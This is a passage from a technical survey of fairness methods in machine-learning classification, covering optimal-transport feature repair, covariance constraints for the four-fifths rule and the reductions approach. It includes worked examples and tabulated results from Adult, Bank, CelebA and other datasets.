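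This trade-off does not carry over to the four-fifths rule. In the SAT example with a cutoff of 500, removing half the unfairness raises the impact ratio only from 0.033 to 0.14, and removing 99% raises it to 0.796, still below the required 0.8. Because unfairness is measured as a squared distance, it also depends on the scale of the scores. If the college halves every score and its cutoff, the unfairness falls to a quarter, but the same people are admitted.

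The weights given to the groups determine how far each group moves. Weights proportional to group size move the minority most of the way toward the majority and keep the average prediction for the whole population the same. Equal weights move both groups to the middle, and weights inversely proportional to size move the majority toward the minority.

These formulas assume the groups' distributions are known exactly. In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Fukuchi (2025) analysed how quickly a repair estimated from a sample approaches the ideal one as the sample grows.

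### Missing group labels

Organisations often have large archives that do not record people's race or other protected attributes. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, propose learning the repair from a small research sample with group labels and then applying it to the archive. The sample might consist of job applicants who stated their religion and gender in a voluntary survey.

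The program divides each feature's range into a grid and uses the research sample to estimate how each group is distributed over it. It then calculates how to move each group to the barycentre. For each new record, the program chooses a nearby grid point and draws the new value at random from the destinations planned for that point.

Langbridge and colleagues simulated 500 research records and 5,000 archive records and measured how much the groups' distributions diverged, where 0 means identical. Repair reduced the divergence in the archive from about 6.3 to 0.4, and larger research samples brought little further improvement. In the Adult data, they used 10,000 research records to repair the ages and weekly working hours of 35,222 other people. The divergence between men and women fell from 0.55 to 0.31 for age and from 1.31 to 0.37 for hours. They did not report impact ratios or accuracy,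 so the repair's effect on a classifier is unknown.

The method still needs a group label for every archive record, because the repair differs by group. Langbridge and colleagues assume that these labels are known or can be estimated accurately. Labeling mistakes could be serious. In the SAT example, a man with the men's average of 400 should receive 475, but if he is mislabeled as a woman, he receives 362.5.

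They also repair one feature at a time to save computation, which leaves differences like those in the two-test example. They compare men and women only within the same level of education, because they do not aim to correct differences in education. Suppose that after repair a classifier selects 50% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates of either sex. If 60% of men and 30% of women are graduates, it selects 34% of the men and 22% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.65.

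Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, apply the same repair to everyone, so they do not need to know each person's group. They need only the distribution of features in each group of a wider population, and they assume that the data represent that population fairly. Because people with the same features receive the same repair, the method can make the groups more alike only by making people with different features harder to tell apart. If everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores 2, the repair has to remove all the information in the score to make the groups match.

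### New applicants and larger datasets, 2025 to 2026

The matching in del Barrio and colleagues' method covers only the people in the dataset, so the program has to match everyone again when a new person applies. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, fit a smooth function through the existing matches and use it to repair new records. The function preserves a many-feature version of rank order, so it avoids abrupt changes. Using it still requires knowing each new person's group and assuming that later applicants resemble earlier ones.

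Matching everyone at once also becomes impractical for very large datasets. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, approximate the barycentre from small random batches, which made the calculation 2 to 50 times faster than methods that use the full sample. Their program can also include differences in labels when it measures the distance between two people. This makes it less likely to average a high earner with a low earner, which would blur the distinction a classifier has to learn. In tests of adapting classifiers to new data, barycentres computed with labels consistently outperformed those computed without them.

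*Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition* (2025) describes a repair that moves both the features and the labels to the barycentre. Unlike Feldman and colleagues' repair, this removes unequal outcomes from the training data, but accuracy on the repaired data then no longer measures how well a classifier predicts the recorded outcomes.

Other researchers leave the features unchanged. *FairWASP*, a method covered in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), chooses how many times to count each record so that outcomes differ between groups by no more than a set limit, while keeping the dataset close to the original. As with Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, the features can still reveal a person's group.

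Better computation has not removed the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several ways of calculating the barycentre by repairing datasets with each, training logistic regression on the repaired data and measuring the impact ratio. Most methods improved the ratio. Methods that work directly on the sampled records tended to improve fairness more but lose accuracy, while those that use neural networks tended to keep accuracy but leave a gap between the groups.

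## Putting the p-percent rule into training, 2015 to 2017

Feature repair requires knowing the group of everyone the classifier scores, and it changes the data without regard to which classifier will use them. Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi, then at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, changed the training instead of the data. Their method looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps a measure of disparity below a chosen limit. Training uses the protected attribute, but the finished classifier is group-blind because it does not use that attribute.

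Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues first described the method in *Learning Fair Classifiers* (2015), which they revised for a conference in 2017 and a journal in 2019. On artificial data, the method made two groups' selection rates almost equal but lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points in one case and 27 in another. The losses were smaller on the Adult income and Bank marketing data, partly because an ordinary classifier has less accuracy to lose there.

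### Why training cannot use the ratio directly

Training is a search for weights with a low loss, which is the sum of the penalties for wrong or uncertain predictions. The program starts with a set of weights, calculates which small change would lower the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats.

The impact ratio cannot guide such a search because it changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.6, and the rejected woman nearest the boundary has a signed distance of −0.2. If a change in the weights raises her distance to −0.1 and nobody crosses the boundary, the ratio is still 0.6, even though the change was a step in the right direction. The ratio jumps to 0.62 only when her distance reaches zero.

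The ratio also makes the problem non-convex. A set of acceptable weights is convex if the average of any two acceptable settings is acceptable too, and standard training methods rely on this property to find the best solution. The employer with two tests shows how the p-percent rule breaks it. Half of group A scores high on both tests and half on neither, while half of group B scores high only on the first and half only on the second. Count a high score as 1 and a low score as 0:

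| Weight on first test | Weight on second test | Cutoff | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The third classifier is the average of the first two. Both of those satisfy the rule perfectly, and the average fails it completely.

### The covariance limit

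Zafar and colleagues replaced the ratio with the covariance between the protected attribute z and the signed distance d(x):

Cov = (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄) × d(x_i)

The sum runs over the N people in the training data, and z̄ is the share of them in group 1. Members of group 1 have a positive multiplier and members of group 0 a negative one, so the formula simplifies to

Cov = π0 × π1 × (average d in group 1 − average d in group 0)

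where π0 and π1 are the groups' shares of the data. The impact ratio compares how many people in each group are on the favorable side of the boundary. The covariance compares how far each group lies from the boundary on average, so it changes smoothly whenever the weights change, even if nobody crosses.

In a linear model, the signed distance is the weighted sum θ·x, where θ is the list of weights. The covariance is then

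Cov = θ·v, with v = (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄) × x_i

The program can calculate v once, before training, because it depends only on the data. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply for a job. The men average two more years of experience, and the women average four more points on a test. If θe is the weight per year and θt the weight per point, the covariance is

¼ × (2θe − 4θt)

With weights of 0.5 per year and 0.05 per point, it is 0.2. Training could bring it down to 0.05 by lowering the weight on experience to 0.2 or raising the weight on the test to 0.2. Of the combinations of weights that reach 0.05, training produces the one that predicts the labels best.

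The full training problem is

minimise L(θ), subject to −c ≤ Cov ≤ c

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss and c, the covariance limit, is zero or a positive number. If two sets of weights both have a covariance between −c and c, so does their average, because the covariance is a fixed multiple of each weight added up. The limit therefore keeps the set of acceptable weights convex. If the loss is also convex, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

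When there are several protected attributes, the program adds a pair of limits for each. An attribute with more than two values, such as race, becomes a series of yes-or-no attributes. The limits for Black applicants then compare them with everyone else, whereas the Uniform Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Separate limits for sex and race can still allow a gap that affects, say, Black women, so Zafar and colleagues suggest adding limits for each combination.

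### Logistic regression and support vector machines

Logistic regression converts the signed distance into a probability of the favorable label:

P(favorable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(x)))

The model gives a person on the boundary a probability of 50%. The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for a probability of 10%, so confident mistakes add the most to the total loss. The total loss is convex, and the fair version adds only the two limits on the covariance.

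For a linear support vector machine, write the label y as 1 if it is favorable and −1 if not. The machine minimises

|θ|² + C × Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i × d(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Small weights mean a wide margin around the boundary. The number ξ_i measures how far record i falls short of the correct edge of the margin, and C, which is unrelated to the covariance limit c, sets how much these shortfalls count. With or without the covariance limits, the optimization problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

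Some data need a curved boundary. A support vector machine can draw one with a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two people are. The signed distance becomes

d(x) = Σ α_j × y_j × k(x_j, x)

and training looks for the numbers α_j, one for each training record. The covariance is again a sum of fixed multiples of the α_j, so the problem is still convex.

### Choosing the limit

An employer has no formula for calculating which value of c will reach four-fifths. Zafar and colleagues found in their experiments that lowering c made selection rates more equal, but they acknowledge that this relationship is only empirical and that an exact one would depend on the classifier and the data. As with Feldman and colleagues' λ and Kamishima and colleagues' η, a user has to try several values and measure the ratio each time.

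A value that works on one dataset may have no effect on another. The factor π0 × π1 is 0.22 for sex in the Adult data and 0.046 for age in the Bank data, where the smaller group is less than 5% of clients. The same gap between the groups' average distances therefore produces almost five times as much covariance in the Adult data as in the Bank data.

The covariance also depends on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight, including the constant term, doubles the covariance without changing any decisions. This may be one reason Zafar and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary support vector machine had the same impact ratio on each dataset but different covariances. When they later limited the covariance for several groups at once, they set each limit as a fraction of the ordinary classifier's covariance.

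Convexity guarantees that no other weights would give both a lower loss and a lower covariance, but an employer would care about accuracy and impact ratio, and the weights may not give the best combination of those. Even a covariance of zero can leave selection rates unequal, a drawback that *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) also describes.

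Small groups make the covariance harder to estimate. Zafar and colleagues expect sparse data to affect their method more than methods that adjust a single finished score, because theirs uses all the features at once. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification*, still applied the covariance limit to image classifiers that learn new categories from a handful of examples. In their illustration, each task has five categories with five training images each, so the program would estimate the covariance from 25 images.

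### A formula for business necessity

If the labels are closely related to the protected attribute, a strict covariance limit may make a classifier too inaccurate to be useful. Zafar and colleagues therefore offered a second version that reverses the roles of fairness and accuracy:

minimise |Cov|, subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

Here θ* is the ordinary classifier's list of weights, and γ is the extra loss the user will accept, as a fraction of the ordinary loss. If the ordinary loss is 1,000 and γ is 0.05, the program finds the lowest covariance possible with a loss of at most 1,050.

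They present this as a way to respect the business necessity defense, which they interpret as a duty to cause the least possible disparate impact at a given level of performance. In a Title VII case, however, that defense concerns whether the practice is justified. The formula is closer to the later search for a less discriminatory alternative. It also assumes that a low loss on past labels is what the business needs, and the user chooses γ.

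According to Zafar and colleagues, γ = 0 gives the greatest fairness possible without reducing accuracy. But logistic regression normally has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, so γ = 0 returns the ordinary classifier with the same impact ratio. Larger values of γ limit the loss, not the number of errors, so a 5% increase in loss does not mean a 5% increase in errors.

### Protecting individuals

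The loss is a sum over individual records, so the program can also limit the loss for each person:

L_i(θ) ≤ (1 + γ_i) × L_i(θ*)

This allows an employer to raise one group's selection rate without taking favorable decisions away from particular members of the other. Suppose a man has the favorable label and the ordinary classifier gives him a probability of 80%. His loss is 0.22, and it would be 0.69 on the decision boundary. Setting γ_i to 2.1 lets his probability fall to about 50% but no further, so he keeps the favorable decision.

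An upper limit on the loss protects only people whose recorded label is favorable. If the classifier selected a man whose label is unfavorable, rejecting him lowers his loss, so the limit can't prevent it. In the 2019 version, Zafar and colleagues describe a more direct condition, which keeps each protected person's signed distance positive. It works whatever the label, and for a linear model it is another linear condition, so the problem stays convex.

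### Rotated artificial data

For their first experiments, Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 records with two features each. They gave each record a favorable or unfavorable label with equal probability, then drew the features from one distribution centered on (2, 2) for favorable labels and another centered on (−2, −2) for unfavorable ones.

To assign each point to a group, they rotated it around the origin by an angle φ and calculated the probability that the rotated point belonged to the favorable cloud rather than the unfavorable one. They used this as the point's probability of being in group 1. When the angle is small, the features that predict the label predict the group almost as well.

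Zafar and colleagues give the accuracy and selection rates of logistic regression without a limit and with two limits, from which the impact ratios follow:

| Angle | Covariance limit | Accuracy | Group 0 selected | Group 1 selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | None | 87% | 33% | 74% | 0.45 |
| 45° | Looser | 82% | 44% | 62% | 0.71 |
| 45° | Tighter | 74% | 50% | 51% | 0.98 |
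| 22.5° | None | 87% | 21% | 87% | 0.24 |
| 22.5° | Looser | 71% | 38% | 62% | 0.61 |
| 22.5° | Tighter | 60% | 47% | 46% | 0.98 |

Neither of the looser limits meets the four-fifths rule. At 45°, a limit that just met the rule would presumably reduce accuracy by between 5 and 13 percentage points. At 22.5°, the classifier would presumably lose between 16 and 27 of the 37 points by which the ordinary classifier beats a coin toss.

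The limit here rotates the decision boundary away from the ordinary one, which separates the two clouds. With c = 0, the classifier may not use the direction in which the groups' averages differ. The smaller the angle, the closer this direction is to the one that separates the clouds. At an angle of zero the two directions would roughly coincide, leaving a linear classifier almost nothing to separate the clouds with.

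A second artificial dataset had two clouds for each label, so it needed a curved boundary. A support vector machine with a kernel was 94% accurate without a limit. With c = 0, the strictest possible limit, accuracy fell to 83% at 45° and 56% at 22.5°. At 22.5°, the classifier selected 45% of group 0 and 37% of group 1, reversing the original advantage. The ratio was 0.82, so even the strictest limit only just satisfied the four-fifths rule.

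### Results on the Adult and Bank data

For both real datasets, Zafar and colleagues trained on a random 70% of the records, tested on the other 30%, and averaged the results over five random splits. An ordinary logistic regression failed the four-fifths rule by a wide margin on both. On the Adult data it was 84.6% accurate and selected 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 0.31. On the Bank data it was 91.1% accurate and selected 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of the others, a ratio of 0.24. Support vector machines gave almost the same results.

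As Zafar and colleagues lowered c, the ratio rose on both datasets, and they report that zero covariance corresponded to equal selection rates. Results on the test records closely matched those on the training records, so the improvement extended to people whose records were not used in training.

For the group-blind classifiers, they plot the loss of accuracy as curves and do not list a figure for each value of p. On the Adult data, the accuracy of all the methods they compared lies roughly between 79% and 85%, so their own method lost at most about six points. On the Bank data, accuracy stays around 90% to 91%.

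These losses look small partly because favorable labels are rare. Predicting the unfavorable label for everyone would be right 75.2% of the time on the Adult data and 88.7% on the Bank data. The ordinary classifier is more accurate than that by 9.4 points on the Adult data and only 2.4 on the Bank data. A loss of five or six points on the Adult data would remove more than half of that advantage.

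Zafar and colleagues also limited the covariance for race in the Adult data, using five categories, and then for race and sex together. The selection rates became nearly equal, with what they call a modest loss in accuracy. The exception was the category "Other", which has only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance reliably.

### Comparison with other methods

Zafar and colleagues first compared their method with Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling, which copies some records near the boundary and drops others. They resampled until the selection rates on the training data were equal, then trained a new classifier on the altered records. On the test data, the new classifier's impact ratio was always below 0.8. As in the earlier example of years of full-time work, balanced training data did not give equal selection rates.

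Kamishima and colleagues' penalty did about as well as the covariance limit. It was slightly less accurate on the Adult data and slightly more accurate on the Bank data. But a classifier trained with the penalty uses each person's protected attribute to make decisions, which Zafar and colleagues regard as disparate treatment. Their own method matched the results without using the attribute in its decisions, which they count as an advantage.

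They did not test Feldman and colleagues' repair, but they objected that changing the data without considering the classifier can cause unpredictable losses in accuracy, and that a linear classifier's weights may be hard to interpret after the feature values change. Their 2019 comparison lists repair among the methods that avoid disparate treatment, although repair uses each applicant's group.

The 2019 version added another competitor, based on work by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues. It trains an ordinary classifier and then chooses a separate cutoff for each group, so that the selection rates are equal and accuracy is as high as possible. This had the best trade-off of all the methods, but it also needs the protected attribute for each decision. For a fairer comparison, Zafar and colleagues gave their own classifier the protected attribute as an extra feature:

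| Logistic regression | Adult: accuracy | Adult: difference in selection rates | Bank: accuracy | Bank: difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 18 points | 91.1% | 19 points |
| Covariance limit, with protected attribute | 83.9% | 9 points | 90.8% | 1 point |
| Separate cutoffs | 82.8% | 1 point | 90.9% | 0 points |

Separate cutoffs nearly equalised the selection rates on the Adult data but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The covariance limit lowered accuracy less but left a difference of 9 points, half the original. That difference satisfies the four-fifths rule only if the classifier selects at least 45% of the better-off group, and the ordinary classifier selected only 26% of men. When Zafar and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs to allow a similar difference, they got 84.0% accuracy and a difference of 7 points, both slightly better than with the covariance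 limit.

The 2019 version measures disparity only by this difference, whereas the 2015 version used the ratio. On the Bank data, even a difference of one percentage point needs checking against the four-fifths rule, because selection rates are low. Rates of 5% and 6% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but rates of 3% and 4% give 0.75, which fails.

### Parity by taking decisions away

On the Bank data, the covariance limit reached parity only by taking favorable decisions away from clients under 25 or over 60. This was the more accurate option because that group had only 1,978 clients, compared with 39,210 aged 25 to 60. Raising the larger group's selection rate from 6% to 25% would take about 7,450 more favorable decisions, while lowering the smaller group's rate from 25% to 6% would remove about 380. Even if all 380 had been correct, reversing them would reduce accuracy by only 0.9 percentage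 points. Training minimizes a loss that counts each client's record equally, and the covariance limit does not distinguish between raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

To avoid such losses, Zafar and colleagues tried both of their business-necessity formulas. When they limited only the total loss, the program still gave the better-off group fewer favorable decisions, though it gave the other group more. When they protected every member of the better-off group whom the ordinary classifier had selected, both groups received more favorable decisions, but accuracy was lower at any given impact ratio.

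This protection greatly reduces accuracy on the Bank data. If the program may not lower the 25% rate, full parity requires it to select at least 25% of clients aged 25 to 60, or about 9,800 people. Only 3,970 people in that group took out a term deposit, so at least 5,800 of the decisions would be wrong. Accuracy could be no higher than about 86%, which is worse than predicting that no client will subscribe. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. An unwanted marketing call may cost the bank little, while a loan to someone who cannot repay it costs much more.

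### Biased and trustworthy labels

Zafar and colleagues recommend equal selection rates mainly where the labels reflect past bias. Where the labels are verifiable, they warn that equalizing the rates could discriminate against qualified candidates, and cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* as a case in which a court found such a practice unlawful.

This recommendation conflicts with how Zafar and colleagues train and test their method. Training searches for the classifier that agrees best with the recorded labels, and the experiments count every disagreement as an error. They acknowledge that they treat the labels in the training and test data as true, and leave biased labels to future work. Their accuracy figures therefore don't separate real mistakes from corrections to past discrimination. As with repair, a classifier trained on biased labels may still choose the wrong people within each group.

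Zafar and colleagues developed a related limit on differences in error rates, for use when the labels can be trusted. It uses the covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distances of misclassified people only, which makes the problem non-convex, so it requires approximate methods. They tested it on Broward County's re-arrest records, where ordinary logistic regression wrongly predicted re-arrest for 35% of the Black defendants and 17% of the white defendants who were not re-arrested. With the limit and race as a feature, this difference fell from 18 points to 3, and accuracy fell from 66.4% to 65.3%. Their public code, *fair classification*, includes both kinds of limit for logistic regression.

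## Why the covariance limit can miss the p-percent rule, 2018 to 2026

The covariance limit controls the groups' average distances from the decision boundary, which can match even when the selection rates differ. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) brought the covariance almost to zero on data describing celebrity photographs, but the difference in selection rates between men and women fell only from 25 percentage points to 21.

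Other methods use the selection rates themselves in training. They can reach a chosen impact ratio on the training data, but the ratio may be lower among new applicants.

### Equal averages, unequal selection rates

Suppose a classifier gives four men signed distances of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four women −1, −1, −1 and +3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and the classifier meets even the strictest limit. But it selects 75% of the men and 25% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.33.

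Zafar and colleagues gave a similar example in 2019. Five of ten men are at +1 and the other five at −1, while five of six women are at −1 and the sixth is at +5. The covariance is zero, but the classifier selects 50% of the men and 17% of the women. They blame the one distant woman and suggest removing such outliers before training. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) also attributes the problem to people far from the boundary, and cites an experiment by Bendekgey and Sudderth in which adding one extreme point greatly shifted the boundary.

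Removing outliers is not always enough, because the groups may differ in spread. If the distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the classifier selects 16% of the first group and 31% of the second, a ratio of 0.51. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) calls a limit based on averages "fairly weak" and adds a limit on differences in spread. The added limit is not convex, and a convex approximation did not consistently change the classifier's fairness or accuracy.

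Equal selection rates do not guarantee a low covariance either. Suppose two men have distances of +1 and −1, and two women have +5 and −1. The classifier selects half of each group, but the average distances are 0 and 2, so the covariance has a magnitude of 0.5. Zafar and colleagues stated in 2017 that equal selection rates make the covariance approximately zero if the training set is large enough, and Zhao and colleagues repeated this in 2020. This is wrong, since a thousand copies of these four records would have the same covariance. A limit below 0.5 would exclude this classifier, even though its impact ratio is 1, and might force training to choose a less accurate one.

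Lohaus and colleagues point out that the covariance also doesn't depend on the constant term in the weighted sum. Adding 2 to every distance in the first example selects 75% of the men and all of the women, while subtracting 2 selects none of the men and 25% of the women. The covariance stays at zero, but the impact ratio changes from 0.33 in the original example to 0.75 after the addition and 0 after the subtraction. An employer who trains with a covariance limit and later moves the cutoff therefore has to measure the ratio again.

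*A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019) uses a condition under which a small covariance does limit the difference in selection rates. One group must be at least as likely as the other to score above every possible cutoff. If the scores are also whole numbers, then

|r1 − r0| ≤ |Cov| / (π0 × π1)

where π0 and π1 are the groups' shares of the data. The four men and four women break the condition, because men are more likely to score above 0 and women are more likely to score above 2. Signed distances are also rarely whole numbers. If everyone in one group is at +0.1 and everyone in the other is at −0.1, the averages differ by only 0.2, but the classifier selects all of one group and none of the other.

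### Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification*, looked for a convex limit that would guarantee a maximum difference in selection rates. They start by rewriting the difference:

r1 − r0 = r1 + (1 − r0) − 1

The difference in selection rates is the share of group 1 selected plus the share of group 0 rejected, minus 1. Each share is the average of a step function, which is 1 for people on one side of the boundary and 0 on the other. Wu and colleagues limit the difference from above by replacing the step with max(0, 1 + d), which is never below it, and from below by replacing the step with min(1, d), which is never above it. Both limits are convex, and formulas based on the dataset give the values for them that would guarantee the chosen maximum difference.

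The formulas use D, the largest difference in selection rates that any classifier could produce on the data, which also appears in del Barrio and colleagues' bound. Wu and colleagues estimated D at 0.967 for sex in the Adult data and 0.516 in Dutch census records. If D is below the chosen maximum, training needs no limit.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments on these two datasets, the new limits produced much smaller differences than the covariance limit did. But Wu and colleagues adjusted the limits to get these results, as a user of the covariance limit would, and classifiers usually can't meet the limits at the values that carry the guarantee. On an artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier satisfied both guaranteed limits for any maximum allowed difference up to 1.13, although a difference can never exceed 1.

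The formulas show why. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 percentage points on the Adult data requires

- U ≤ 1.08, where U is the average of max(0, 1 + d) in group 1 plus the average of max(0, 1 − d) in group 0
- V ≥ 0.92, where V is the average of min(1, d) in group 1 plus the average of min(1, −d) in group 0.

But U is at least V + 2 for every classifier. With these functions, the two limits are compatible only if the permitted difference is at least D, and every classifier stays within a difference that large.

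Wu and colleagues also give a version for the ratio, which they did not test. For the four-fifths rule it is r1 + 1.25 × (1 − r0) ≤ 1.25, again with the steps replaced. (Their printed formula has a sign error and counts the selected members of group 0 instead of the rejected ones.)

### Tests on six datasets

Lohaus and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, SearchFair, on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. They left the protected attribute out of the features and set every method to equalize selection rates. They used each method to train one classifier with a straight boundary and, with a kernel, one with a curved boundary. For each classifier, the table gives the difference in selection rates on test records, in percentage points, followed by the error rate.

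| Data and boundary | No limit | Covariance limit of zero | SearchFair | Error if everyone gets the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, straight | 25; 16% | 21; 16% | 2; 19% | 48% |
| CelebA, curved | 20; 15% | 17; 15% | 1; 17% | 48% |
| Adult, straight | 25; 19% | 0; 24% | 0; 24% | 24% |
| Adult, curved | 21; 18% | 20; 18% | 1; 24% | 24% |
| Dutch census, straight | 17; 19% | 3; 23% | 2; 23% | 48% |
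| Dutch census, curved | 16; 19% | 13; 20% | 2; 23% | 48% |
| Communities and Crime, straight | 65; 16% | 15; 27% | 1; 33% | 34% |
| Communities and Crime, curved | 67; 14% | 45; 20% | 2; 32% | 34% |
| COMPAS, straight | 20; 34% | 3; 42% | 3; 45% | 46% |
| COMPAS, curved | 20; 32% | 12; 35% | 7; 40% | 46% |

CelebA lists attributes of celebrity photographs, such as black hair or eyeglasses, and the classifiers predicted whether the person was smiling. With a straight boundary, the covariance limit reduced the gap between men's and women's average distances from it from 0.51 to 0.02 but hardly changed the selection rates. Lohaus and colleagues report differences in selection rates rather than ratios, but a difference above 20 percentage points always fails the four-fifths rule.

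The covariance limit did worse with curved boundaries on most of the datasets. A flexible classifier can change the distances of a few people without changing their decisions. Suppose the average distance of 100 women is 0.5 below the men's. If one woman who is already selected moves 50 units further from the boundary, the averages become equal and no decision changes. In a separate test on the Adult data, tightening the covariance limit did not change the selection rates of the most flexible classifiers.

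Lohaus and colleagues initially chose each classifier's flexibility based on accuracy alone. When they also considered fairness, the covariance limit matched SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a straight boundary. They object that with this approach, it is unclear whether the limit or the simpler classifier made the selection rates more equal.

SearchFair's small differences in selection rates are less impressive on some of the datasets. On the Adult data, its error rate is the same as that of a classifier that selects nobody, which has zero difference in selection rates but an undefined impact ratio. On the Communities and Crime data, it does only one or two points better than giving everyone the same decision. The Dutch and CelebA results are better evidence that the method can equalise selection rates and still make useful predictions.

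### Searching for equal rates

SearchFair also uses a convex stand-in for the difference in selection rates, but it checks the actual selection rates after training. It minimises

loss + λ × stand-in + a penalty on complexity

The classifier favors one group at λ = 0 and usually favors the other at a high enough λ. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, the true difference changes continuously in between, so it must be zero at some λ. The program tries the midpoint, measures the true difference there, keeps the half of the range in which the sign changes, and repeats this ten times.

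The stand-in can therefore be crude, as long as raising λ eventually reverses the advantage. The theorem guarantees equal rates, apart from sampling error, but not accuracy, so SearchFair can end up with a classifier that selects almost nobody.

### Putting a price on unequal rates

For a fixed p, the p-percent rule can go into training without any stand-in. The four-fifths rule requires

r0 − 0.8 × r1 ≥ 0

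and a second condition with the groups exchanged prevents overshooting. Division has disappeared, and each condition is a weighted sum of selection rates. Training can then minimise

error + λ × (0.8 × r1 − r0)

where the multiplier λ is a price for breaking the rule. If the classifier fails the rule, the program raises the price and trains again.

The selection rates still jump when someone crosses the boundary, and averaging two acceptable sets of weights can still give an unacceptable one, as in the earlier example of the employer with two tests. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid the second problem by choosing at random among several classifiers. If the employer tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which test counts, instead of averaging the weights, it still selects half of each group. A random mixture's selection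 rates and error rate are averages of its members' rates, so mixing acceptable classifiers always gives an acceptable result.

They deal with the jumps by turning the price into weights on the training records, which ordinary training programs can use.

### One round of the reduction

Suppose the training data have 100 women (group 0) and 100 men (group 1), and the only condition is r0 ≥ 0.8 × r1. A round of Agarwal and colleagues' procedure goes as follows:

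1. **Set the price.** The program keeps a running total θ, which starts at 0, and sets λ = B × e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where B is the highest price allowed. If B is 0.5, the first price is 0.25.
2. **Work out each person's costs.** A wrong prediction costs 1. Because each group is half of the data, selecting a woman also earns a credit of 2λ = 0.5, and selecting a man costs an extra 2 × 0.8 × λ = 0.4.
3. **Turn the costs into weights.** A record's weight is the difference between the cost of selecting the person and the cost of rejecting them, and its label for training is the cheaper of the two decisions.
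4. **Train a classifier** on the weighted records and add it to the mixture of all the classifiers so far.
5. **Check the mixture.** The program stops if neither a different classifier nor a different price would change the total by more than a set tolerance.
6. **Update the total.** If the new classifier selects 30% of women and 50% of men, it misses the condition by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. The program adds this to θ, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 2, θ becomes 0.2 and the next price is 0.275.

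| Group and label | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Weight, first round | Weight, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, favorable | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Women, unfavorable | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Men, favorable | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Men, unfavorable | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.44 |

The weights resemble those in Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, but reweighing calculates them once from the labels, while the reduction keeps adjusting them to the classifiers' selection rates. With a higher B, the multiplier could rise above 0.5. Selecting a woman with an unfavorable label would then carry a smaller penalty than rejecting her, so the program would train on her record as if its label were favorable.

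The method works with any classifier that can use weights, and it does not need the protected attribute to make decisions. Agarwal and colleagues guarantee the lowest training error among all mixtures that meet the conditions, within the set tolerance. This guarantee assumes that training finds the best classifier for each set of weights, which ordinary training only approximates. Because the method produces a mixture of classifiers, two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

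Their own examples compare each group's selection rate with the rate for everyone, instead of the four-fifths rule. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents a version in the AIF360 toolkit, notes that two groups' selection rates can differ by up to twice the limit the user sets. One group can be above the overall rate by the full limit and the other below it by the same amount. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows a difference of 10 percentage points, which meets the four-fifths rule only if the higher selection rate is at least 50%.

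### True rates and a smooth stand-in

Neural networks learn by making many small changes to their weights, guided by a gradient that measures how the loss changes with each weight. Selection rates change only in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. *Two-player games for efficient non-convex constrained optimization* (Andrew Cotter, Heinrich Jiang and Karthik Sridharan, 2019) uses a smooth approximation of the selection rates to choose the direction of each change, and the true rates to decide how heavily to penalize violations of the constraint.

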